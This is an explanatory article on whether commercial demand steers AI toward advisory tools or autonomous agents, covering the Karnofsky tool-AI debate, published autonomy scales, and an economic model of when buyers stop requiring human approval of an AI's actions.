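# Has commercial demand steered AI towards autonomous agents or away from them?

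## The claim that markets pay for tools and not for agents

Artificial intelligence (AI) products differ in how much they leave to the user. A navigation app proposes a route that the driver still has to drive, whereas a self-driving car takes its passenger to the destination. Since about 2011, a loose group of philanthropists, programmers and science fiction writers have argued over which kind of product paying customers will prefer. Some argued that commercial AI would not become autonomous, because customers would want help they could direct and overrule, and companies would build whatever sells. Others replied that customers want the job done and will pay extra not to be involved.

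The answer matters to people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, because a system that only gives advice leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. If customers' preferences kept AI in that role, much of the danger they foresee might never arise, even without regulation. Commercial demand here means what customers pay for. Investors, governments and research funders also pay for AI, sometimes for kinds that no customer has asked for, so their spending is weak evidence of commercial demand.

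### A tool reports the best action and an agent carries it out

The vocabulary of the debate comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 forum post by Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The post explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would act in the world to maximise some quantity. He pointed out that Google Maps only rates possible routes by length, expected traffic and similar considerations, and displays the best one. The user can change the settings to see another route, print the route or email it to a friend, and decides whether to drive it.

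Karnofsky generalised the example into two short sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarises this calculation for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes A.

Tool AI is a system that works out an answer or recommendation and leaves the action to a person, while an agent chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself. Only the agent has execution authority, which is permission to act without a person approving each action first. On this account, a tool can be as intelligent as an agent. Karnofsky's examples included Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson ran as an agent on the show and spoke its answers, but the same program could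 instead display its top candidate answers, each with a score.

Karnofsky had sketched the idea as a few lines of code a year earlier, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program runs through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, rates that outcome by what the user asked for, and reports the best action in its last line. Tallinn asked whether it would not be rather trivial to add a main loop that used the same predictions to pursue a goal directly, which would make the adviser an agent. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." If Tallinn was right, turning a tool of this design into an agent takes little engineering, at least where the action is something a computer can do by itself. The difference between them would then depend largely on what people choose to do with the software,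 which market demand can influence.

### Who made the market claim, and what they ruled out

Karnofsky's 2012 post was mostly about what engineers could build and what would be safe, but he discussed demand in his emails to Tallinn. He wrote that pretty much all software to date had worked as a partner to people, making predictions and suggestions and helping them examine the results. He expected general-purpose AI to do the same, partly because software of this sort "is most useful to and safe for humans". In the forum discussions of tool AI, one commenter's intuition was that there would be more incentive to build tools, because people want them, and that agents might come later for aesthetic reasons, as pets or hoped-for equals.

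In his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity*, the novelist Charles Stross argued that human intelligence survived because it helped primates survive, and that much of what came with it is useless to somebody who has spent heavily on a machine and wants it to work. (The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence surpasses that of its makers.) He thought builders would leave out sleep, laziness and "having motivations of its own". He did not want his self-driving car to argue about where to go, or his robot housekeeper to watch sport on television. He expected machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

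Ramez Naam, also a novelist, gave the claim its most commercial form in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published as a guest post on Stross's blog in 2014. He wrote that Google Search was almost certainly the most successful and profitable AI in the world, and that nothing in it was heading towards sentience. He argued that sentience would bring Google no advantage, and that building it would take a research project of unknown length, with costs that nobody could cap, "for no obvious outcome". Naam called this "a huge lack of incentive". He asked readers whether they would like a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might one day not feel like driving them, ask for a raise, or refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods, and suggested that they ask the same about their search engine and their toaster.

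The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related forecast in *Wired* the same year. The Dish's *Artificial Obtuseness* (2014) reproduces his prediction that 99 percent of the AI people met over the next ten years would be narrow and specialised, able to drive a car but not to converse. History of Information quotes his wish for a self-driving car that focuses on the road. He also thought that sellers would advertise their most expensive AI services as free of consciousness. The 99 percent figure is hard to check because spam filters and search rankings still count as narrow AI, but by 2024 the best-known AI product, ChatGPT, was general-purpose.

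These examples are odd support for the claim that markets will limit AI to giving advice, because the products in them act on their own. Kelly's, Stross's and Naam's cars all drive themselves. Stross's housekeeper presumably cleans the house without asking permission for each task. Naam also named a product he thought people would be eager to buy, an AI secretary "who could take complex instructions, execute on them", and represent its owner in dealings with others. Such a secretary would have considerable authority to act in its owner's affairs.

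Naam ruled out systems with their own goals, meaning aims that no user or operator gave them. (He treated having such goals and being sentient as one package, though a program might pursue an aim that nobody gave it without feeling anything.) His version of the market claim is compatible with autonomous execution, and Stross's essay can be read the same way. An economic argument against machines with wills of their own is therefore not an argument against machines that do whole jobs unsupervised. Readers who take Naam's car as support for tool AI misread the example, which supports the opposite view.

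In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, William Hertling (2014) replied to Naam that there was no lack of incentive. Buyers want initiative, he wrote, such as a car that finds a faster route and acts to avoid an accident, or a customer service agent that keeps callers happy while controlling costs. Hertling thought this required something like opinions and sentience. But the goals in his examples all belong to the car's owner or the business running the call centre, so Naam could have accepted every example. As evidence of funding, Hertling cited the American BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project, both funded by governments, along with AI companies and research projects whose money he did not trace to customers. He also reported that more than half of a conference audience raised their hands when he asked who would want Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend.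 That is closer to demand for a machine with a character of its own, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay for one.

In his Overcoming Bias post *Stross on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that most thoughtful believers in a singularity would probably agree that designers of hand-coded AI would make it solicitous. But he did not think this helped much in predicting when AI would arrive or how fast it would improve. Others have challenged the market claim or related ideas more directly. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes users from tools to agents. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single goal-driven mind, and the AI forecaster Katja Grace has questioned how strongly economic pressure favours such minds.

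### The argument in four premises

To get from these remarks to the conclusion that commercial AI will not become autonomous takes four premises.

1. Buyers want systems that they can direct.
2. A system that only advises delivers nearly all the value of one that acts.
3. Developers build what buyers pay for.
4. Commercial AI so far has consisted of tools.

Therefore commercial AI will stay tool-like.

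Hardly anybody disputes premise 1, and the jokes about opinionated cars support it well enough. But it doesn't settle the choice between tools and agents, because people can want to direct a system and still give it a lot of authority over how to carry out the task. One participant in the forum debate compared looking up the way to the airport on Google Maps with getting into a taxi and naming the airport. The taxi passenger directs the driver but doesn't approve any of the turns.

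Premise 2 has to close that gap, but those who made the market claim offered little support for it. Karnofsky thought that a general AI running as a tool "could be extraordinarily useful". That may well be true, but the argument requires the tool to be nearly as useful as the agent would be, since otherwise the buyer has a reason to want the agent. Google Maps is an awkward example because it takes over the planning, which might take a driver a few minutes, and leaves the driving, which might take an hour. The premise seems more plausible where the recommendation is most of the job, as with a translation or the answer to a factual question. When somebody must make the same small decision thousands of times a day, each piece of advice takes nearly as much attention as the decision itself, so the premise seems less plausible. Premise 2 is probably true of some products and false of others,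 and the proportion is an empirical question.

Premise 3 is that developers build what buyers pay for, but buyers are not the only people with money or motives. Naam asked why anyone would build a sentient machine, as if no one would without a business case. A reader of Stross's essay had already answered that he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. Ease of construction matters too. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had come to put less weight on his own distinction between tools and agents, partly because of what he had learned about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. He thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He did not give up on tools, but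 he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. If he was right about the relative difficulty, developers could end up making agents because they cost less to build, whatever customers would prefer.

Some writers now accept premise 3 and draw the opposite conclusion from it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a commercial reason for AI laboratories' push towards agents: "Their users want it." These agents run on language models, which developers train to predict text, then to follow instructions and, since about 2024, to carry out long tasks. As evidence, the page quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and it cites announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google. These sellers' statements are good evidence of what the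 companies hoped to sell, but much weaker evidence of what customers had already paid for. The same passage mentions that investors were excited, and their money could have led to the same announcements even if there had been no customers.

Premise 4 is historical. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that every software application he knew of worked essentially like Google Maps. This mostly fits expert systems, which applied rules drawn from human specialists and were the first AI programs to sell widely, in the 1980s. But the premise was already too strong when he wrote. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum thread about this part of his post, commenters mentioned high-frequency trading algorithms, aircraft autopilots, scripts that monitor servers and email alerts, and a robot that cleaned one commenter's living room. At most, then, commercial AI had *mostly* consisted of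 tools, and even that depends on what one counts. Tools might outnumber agents among products, but agents would account for more decisions, because a trading program can make more of them in a morning than a person can review in a year.

Karnofsky wrote that practically all software to date "can (and usually does) run as a tool". Whether software can run as a tool depends on its design, so only the part in brackets, which is about how people use it, could be evidence of what they want.

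### Why an absence of agents is hard to interpret

Suppose that premise 4 holds for some line of business, and that every AI product sold there only gives advice. Buyers may prefer such products, as the market claim infers, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Buyers may have wanted an agent when nobody could make one that worked. Or the law may have forbidden it. Where only a licensed clinician may sign a prescription, for example, a hospital cannot use a program that issues prescriptions by itself, however accurate the program is and however overworked the clinicians are.

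The forecast depends on which of these explanations is right. If nobody wanted agents, better technology will not create a market for them, and commercial AI should stay tool-like. If agents were unwanted only because they failed, they will sell as soon as they work, and the long history of tools does not help predict what comes next. If law was the obstacle, adoption depends on legislators and regulators, and may come suddenly and in some countries before others.

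Karnofsky combined two explanations when he told Tallinn that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you manage to hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". In 2011 it was certainly not easy, but nobody could really tell whether it was tempting, since no such car was for sale. Elsewhere in the emails he said that people do not connect software to something that acts until they are "very confident in the safety of doing so". In the 2012 post he imagined operators letting an AI gather data with less and less human review, skipping particular checks once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. On that view, tools were prevalent at least partly because people had little trust in the software of the day, and that trust can grow.

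The AI secretary that Naam described is a clearer example. He said there would be lots of demand for it, yet no product on the market in 2014 did what he described. Someone who judged demand by the products available that year might have concluded that nobody wanted one.

The explanations also overlap. Gwern, who expects agents to win in the end, lists legal regulation and the fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow or stop their adoption. A firm that turns down an agent for fear of a rare disaster does not want the agent, in a sense, but it is objecting to how often errors happen or how much they cost rather than to agents themselves, and it might change its mind if either came down. Liability rules work in a similar way, because they don't forbid agents but make the same mistake more expensive.

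The most direct evidence for distinguishing between the explanations comes from buyers whose software asks for approval before each action but has a setting to stop it asking. Capability and law are the same in both modes, so the buyer's choice should show whether they value being asked. But many people never change default settings, and a buyer may keep approval on because the product still makes mistakes. It therefore helps to follow the same buyers over time and see whether they relax the setting as they gain experience, and whether they do so first for actions that are easy to undo.

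Timing is also informative. If a product becomes more reliable while the rules stay the same, and customers then start to let it act, poor reliability was probably what had held them back. If the product becomes very reliable, the law permits it to act, the price is reasonable and customers still buy only the advice, that would strongly support premise 2, and the market claim would deserve much more credit than its critics have given it. The natural way to test the effect of law is to compare places with the same technology but different rules, or the months before and after a rule changes.

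What people already pay other people to do is also evidence of demand for agents. Customers hire taxi drivers as well as buying maps, and employers pay secretaries to answer letters even though a book of model letters would cost far less. This spending shows that demand for delegated action exists, and roughly how large it is. It somewhat overstates demand for AI agents, because people who hire a human are partly paying for somebody to hold responsible. An employer can dismiss a careless secretary or sue a dishonest one.

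## What makes a system autonomous

Companies and researchers use the word "agent" for quite different products. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic means a language model that directs its own process and use of software tools. A household thermostat arguably meets OpenAI's definition but clearly not Anthropic's.

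Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding or approving, so it is more useful to ask how autonomous a product is than whether it is autonomous. Products differ in what they may do without asking, how wide a task they take on, and how long they work between human checks. A product can be high on one of these scales and low on another.

### Execution authority, breadth of task and length of run

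Execution authority has four levels. A system may advise and leave the action to a person. It may act after approval, as when a program drafts a payment and a manager releases it. It may announce an action and go ahead unless somebody objects in time. Or it may act alone, perhaps reporting afterwards. If the manager is asleep or busy, a payment that needs approval waits, but one that is only open to a veto goes out.

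Tasks range in breadth from one fixed decision, such as whether the heating should be on, to varied choices within one domain, then whole jobs with many kinds of step, and finally open-ended goals such as "increase this shop's profits". Somebody who sets an open-ended goal does not know which actions will follow from it, so agreeing to the goal does not amount to agreeing to the actions.

The length of an unsupervised run is the time between human checks. For programs that write software, the engineer Addy Osmani suggests in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) that teams track the average time between interventions and the longest unattended run that ended in accepted work. The requirement that the work be accepted is important because an agent can run all weekend and produce nothing usable. It helps to count decisions as well as hours. A thermostat runs for years, but each of its decisions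 does not depend on the one before. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps in an hour, each building on the last, so an early mistake can spoil the rest.

The scales partly depend on each other. A program that needs approval for every action cannot run unattended for longer than one action, while one that needs approval only to spend money might run for days without it.

### Own goals and sentience are separate properties

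None of this requires a system to have aims that nobody gave it, or to feel anything. A program that ran a firm's advertising all year, choosing the wording, websites and bids to meet a sales target set by the firm, would be high on all three scales without having any goals of its own. A financial adviser program that slanted its recommendations towards some aim of its own would still have the lowest level of execution authority.

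Some writers reserve the word "autonomous" for systems with goals of their own. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues that an AI expresses only its programmers' priorities unless it is "truly autonomous", and that no such AI yet existed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard for automated driving, avoids the word, partly because even the most advanced driving systems are not "self-governing" and obey their users. This usage is reasonable, but it puts a parking sensor and a driverless taxi in the same class, and the difference between them matters to car buyers.

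*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) tries to measure self-direction separately, using an "idle-gap test". The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then observes whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state. Presgraves rated six products and judged that everything the three task agents among them (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes) did while idle depended on triggers. Only Airi passed, a companion program that Presgraves had built himself. He was also the only rater, and he scored the other five products from public documentation and known behaviour.

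The test shows who starts an activity, which is not quite the same as whose goal the activity serves. A companion program that sends unprompted messages may be doing what its developer designed it to do. A system that does nothing until somebody gives it a task could also pursue an aim of its own during that task. The result for task agents is still useful because it shows that a product can work by itself for long stretches and yet wait for a customer to start it.

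### What the published scales measure

Many later scales of autonomy derive from one for underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten ways to divide work between an operator and a computer, from fully manual control to a machine that does the whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the list its familiar form in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 2 the computer offers the operator all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it acts if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts alone, and the levels differ in how much it tells the operator.

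This scale measures almost nothing but execution authority, in finer steps than the four above. It leaves out breadth and length of run. Sheridan and Verplank wrote that nobody had fully autonomous undersea robots or understood how to build them. They recommended adding modest computer help to vehicles that people controlled, and did not forecast a climb to level 10.

SAE International's six levels describe who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, a person is still the driver and must supervise. At Level 3, the system drives, but somebody must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help, but it works only in the conditions its manufacturer designed it for. Level 5 removes that restriction. The standard states that the system's role and its operating conditions are separate,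 but combines them for simplicity. As a result, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a car that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather may be at Level 3. Manufacturers assign the level based on what they intended the system to do, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still counts as the driver. The level may therefore help a court, but it is a poor guide to who is actually watching the road.

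*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that make a system more of an agent and leaves consciousness aside.

- Underspecification is how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective.
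- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another or look a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Of their four features, directness of impact corresponds to execution authority, and underspecification is close to breadth. Long-term planning differs from a long unsupervised run, since a chess program can look many moves ahead while a person checks each suggestion. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work without an operator but only within tight limits. On the three scales, the same robots rate high in authority and length of run, and very low in breadth. The four features have no graded levels, so they are of limited use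 for ranking products.

Scales of autonomy for language-model agents tend to define levels by what the user does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent consults an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only watch or switch it off. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy. Their proposed test fits this argument poorly because it finds the least human help an agent needs to succeed, which is a measure of ability.

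In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) separate the two more strictly, giving each agent one level for what it can do and another for what the company allows. They compare this with an employee who could do a job alone but has to ask first. But their permission levels also rise in breadth, from a single local task to running an organisation. That suits office software but leaves no sensible level for a narrow device that acts alone. A thermostat would be on the bottom level, where people carry out the task by calling on the system, even though it switches the boiler by itself.

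*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents on four separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and generality. It places AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, level with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy but two steps below it on effect. Osmani also considers how many agents run at once and who coordinates them, which the other scales omit. The number matters because a person who checks one agent every hour is supervising far more closely than a person who checks fifty.

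### Four hard cases

A thermostat acts alone for years, making the same fixed decision. Its owner sets the temperature but does not approve each decision to turn the boiler on or off. Even a very simple machine can therefore have high authority and run for a long time.

A *spam filter* also acts alone, because it moves a message before the recipient can see it or stop the move. The action is easy to undo, since the recipient can search the junk folder later. A filter that deletes the message outright has the same execution authority, but its mistakes are more serious. Zheng and colleagues build reversibility into their levels. Treating it separately, as part of how serious a mistake is, makes it possible to see whether buyers grant more authority where mistakes are less serious.

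A *chess engine* advises when a player uses it to analyse a game and acts alone when it is the opponent. Watson could also run either way. Execution authority belongs to whoever decides on an action, even if someone else carries it out. When AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the DeepMind programmer Aja Huang placed its stones on the board but had no say in the moves, so AlphaGo had execution authority and was not just advising him.

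The same reasoning greatly complicates Karnofsky's use of the navigation app to define a tool. SAE International treats the choice of route as the user's, even when navigation software makes part of that choice. That is accurate for a driver who looks at the map and thinks about the route, but Gwern points out that the more people trust such a program, the less they check it, and describes drivers as becoming "appendages" of the app. A driver who follows the app's directions without checking them is in roughly Huang's position, except that the driver is free to refuse.

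Millions of such drivers can also produce traffic that none of them chose. Suppose that 4,000 people drive across a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A short side street connects the two narrow roads, but few people know about it until an app recommends it. The first driver to follow the advice uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Once everyone does so, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. Nobody gains by ignoring the app, because switching back to a wide road would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

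This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everybody down. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of causing it, especially in Los Angeles, though the accusations don't prove that they do. In the example, even a driver who checked every recommendation would accept it, because the advice is correct for each driver individually, but nobody approves the traffic that results when everyone follows it.

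A nominal tool can therefore steer outcomes in two ways, through users who have stopped deciding and through the combined effect of decisions that users still make. Only the first raises the app's execution authority. How users respond to bad advice is better evidence that they have stopped deciding than how often they accept advice, because people who still decide for themselves also accept good advice. If drivers follow the app on to a road that they can see is closed, it is deciding for them in practice. It still has no goal of its own, since it takes them where they asked to go.

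### Does one line of code abolish the distinction?

The distinction between tools and agents may seem too small to matter if the same program can either advise or act. Tallinn suggested that a simple loop would turn Karnofsky's adviser into an agent, a one-line change that would leave the program's intelligence unchanged. Feng and colleagues give this objection some support by observing that an agent that needs one simple approval before it can earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

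Some tools can become agents overnight, so calling a product a tool is a poor guarantee that it will still be one next year. But a small change to the code can greatly alter the arrangement between the people involved, just as firms care a great deal about who may sign a cheque even though signing one takes a second.

An online shop might have a program assess 600 refund requests a day and a clerk spend 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals take five hours of paid work a day, and a customer who writes on Friday evening waits until Monday. If the shop lets the program pay refunds directly, the customer gets the money in seconds and the clerk can do other work. But if the program refunds a fraudster, no clerk has checked the request, and the shop is responsible for having let the program pay. Zheng and colleagues mark this change from recommending to paying on their scale as the point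 where "failures become actions rather than advice". *The AI Agent Index* (2025) similarly distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm through users who act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly.

A buyer pays either to remove the delay, the wages and the responsibility or to keep them under control. The buyer may well value that one line of code more than the rest of the program, or refuse it at any price. The observation by Feng and colleagues holds where the user would approve anything, because the buyer is then paying for a clerk who adds delay and catches no mistakes.

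The line of code also doesn't change the system's breadth of task. No change of permission would enable a route finder to run a company. The table shows how much a system's ratings can differ between scales. The thermostat is at the top for authority and length of run, while a far more capable coding agent, set to ask before every command, ranks above it only in breadth.

| Scale | Steps, from least to most autonomous | Thermostat | Coding agent set to ask before every command |
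|---|---|---|---|
| Execution authority | Advises; acts after approval; acts unless stopped; acts alone | Acts alone | Acts after approval |
| Breadth of task | One fixed decision; varied choices in one domain; a whole job; an open-ended goal | One fixed decision | A whole job, such as fixing a fault in a program |
| Length of unsupervised run | One action; minutes or hours; days; months or longer | Months or longer | One action |

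## When a buyer gains by dropping human approval

An online shop that has a clerk approve every refund is paying the clerk to catch the program's mistakes. Whether the money is well spent depends on how many mistakes the clerk catches and what each would have cost. Working this out also tests premise 2 of the market claim (a system that only advises delivers nearly all the value of one that acts).

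### The break-even stake

Suppose that a system makes a wrong decision with probability *e*, and that a mistake costs the buyer *L* if nobody stops it. A reviewer costs *c* per decision, including the cost of the delay, and catches a share *q* of the mistakes. If the system acts alone, mistakes cost the buyer *eL* per decision on average. With approval, the buyer pays the reviewer and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *e*(1 − *q*)*L*. Review therefore prevents losses of *eqL* at a price of *c*, and the buyer gains by dropping it when

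*L* < *c* / (*e* × *q*)

The amount on the right is the break-even stake, the loss per mistake below which approval costs more than it saves.

Suppose a review costs $2, the system errs 2 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors. Over 10,000 decisions, the reviewer costs $20,000 and catches 140 of the 200 mistakes, at about $143 each. If the developer then cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent, the reviewer still catches 70 percent of errors, but that is only 14 mistakes for the same $20,000. Review then saves the buyer money only if the average mistake costs more than about $1,430. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an economic analysis, likewise concludes that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

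Premise 2 depends on how the cost of review compares with the value of the task. Suppose the error rate is 2 percent and a mistake costs $50. If each decision is worth $100 to the buyer, the system yields $97.70 with approval and $99 without, so the adviser delivers nearly 99 percent of the agent's value and premise 2 is true. If each decision is worth $3, the system yields $0.70 with approval and $2 without, so the adviser delivers only 35 percent and the premise is false. But in both cases the buyer gains $1.30 per decision by dropping approval, or $1.3 million a year for a firm that makes a million such decisions annually. So even where premise 2 is true, buyers won't necessarily stay with tools.

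Buyers can also review only some decisions. If a mistake costs $500, a $2 review is worth paying for only when the chance of error is above about 0.6 percent. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) frames a company's problem as automating as much as possible while keeping errors among the released answers within the standard that human experts set. This only works if the system's confidence reliably indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the other 29.6 percent.

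The buyer also has to find out the error rate. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that if *k* checked drafts in a row contain no failures, the buyer can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*k*. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 percent therefore takes about 1,500 clean checks in a row, which cost $3,000 at $2 each. A new product may thus spend its first months as a tool even if every buyer intends to let it act without approval.

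### Reviewers who reject good actions

The simple model leaves out the good actions that a reviewer wrongly blocks. If the reviewer blocks 1 percent of good actions and each wrong rejection costs $50, the break-even stake rises from $143 to about $178 at the higher error rate, and from $1,430 to about $1,785 at the lower one. At the lower rate, the reviewer blocks about 100 good actions for every 14 bad ones, so if a wrong rejection costs as much as a mistake by the system, the reviewer does more harm than good however high the stake is.

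Experiments have found something close to this. In 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid about 1,500 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). The participants could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading language model, of the probability that each statement was true. They classified 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, compared with the 73.3 percent they would have scored by always following the model. They did better than the model when its estimate was uncertain. When it put the probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to copy it, but they often didn't, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out for themselves. The best policy was to use the model's answer when its estimate was confident and leave the other statements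 to people, which raised accuracy to 74.9 percent in a second round.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, with web access. Alone, the model is 86.4 percent accurate. Accuracy falls to 83.0 percent if a person makes every final decision with the model's help. The best division of work sends 13.9 percent of the statements to people and raises accuracy to 86.7 percent, so selective review still helps a little. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were also amateurs, who might have more to learn from a model than specialists would.

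Specialists do not always gain from advice either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an image classifier published in 2019. Measured against the assessments of a panel of five experienced specialists, the classifier was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Patients' clinical histories did improve their diagnoses, so the radiologists could contribute information that the classifier lacked. The best arrangement gave most cases to either a radiologist or the classifier alone, and few to a radiologist with the classifier's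 help.

This poses a problem for premise 2, which relies on the assumption that people can use advice, because a good recommendation is of little use to someone who overrules it at the wrong times.

### Reviewers who stop paying attention

A reviewer who catches 70 percent of mistakes when one appears every 50 decisions may catch a smaller share when one appears every 500. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly click to let an agent continue stop looking closely at what they are approving. If the share of mistakes caught falls to 35 percent as the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the break-even stake doubles again, to about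 $2,860, which gives the buyer a stronger financial reason to reduce review.

An older experiment suggests that good AI can have this effect on professionals. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The fact-checkers in the 2024 experiment spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when GPT-4o predicted with certainty that it was true than when the prediction was undecided. Some of this reduction was sensible, because a confident prediction leaves less to find out.

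Lijo calculates how long a reviewer should spend checking an AI's draft. In his example, a defect takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking is not worth the time if fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true rate should check for about 12 minutes if 10 percent are defective, and for less than one minute if 1 percent are. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with a defect, so a better AI within this range saves the reviewer time but does not improve the finished work. A reviewer who believes the defect rate is a tenth of what it really is can save about 12 minutes of checking per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the extra defects.

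Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer in place of a person. When the instructions gave the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs.

People who do check also miss some mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment where participants used a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", meaning it passed all the displayed tests but broke a less obvious requirement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed the fault.

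Better tools can make review more worthwhile. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant that supplied citations made them 6.0 percent more accurate and cut their time by over 25 percent. In the simple model, if a reviewer costs $1.50 and catches 80 percent of mistakes, the break-even stake at a 2 percent error rate falls from $143 to about $94, so approval is worth keeping for more decisions. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

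It is uncertain how far these results carry over to paid work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), much research on oversight either relies on artificial checking tasks or has no experiments. A programmer whose own product will break if they miss an error may check more carefully than a study participant earning a few cents per correct answer.

### Mistakes that spread, stick or fall on somebody else

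An average error rate does not show how mistakes are distributed. Suppose the shop's program handles 1,000 refunds a day and is flawless, except that once every 500 days a faulty update makes every decision wrong. Its error rate is 0.2 percent, but a clerk who notices ten strange refunds can stop the other 990. Review then catches about 99 percent of mistakes, and the break-even stake falls from $1,430 to about $1,010. The shop would learn almost nothing about such a fault from the 1,500 clean checks that seemed to establish the program's reliability, because they would cover only a day and a half. If a thousand simultaneous losses would bankrupt the shop, even the average cost of a mistake is the wrong figure to use. The shop could get most of the protection without approving every refund if somebody watched the daily totals and could halt the program.

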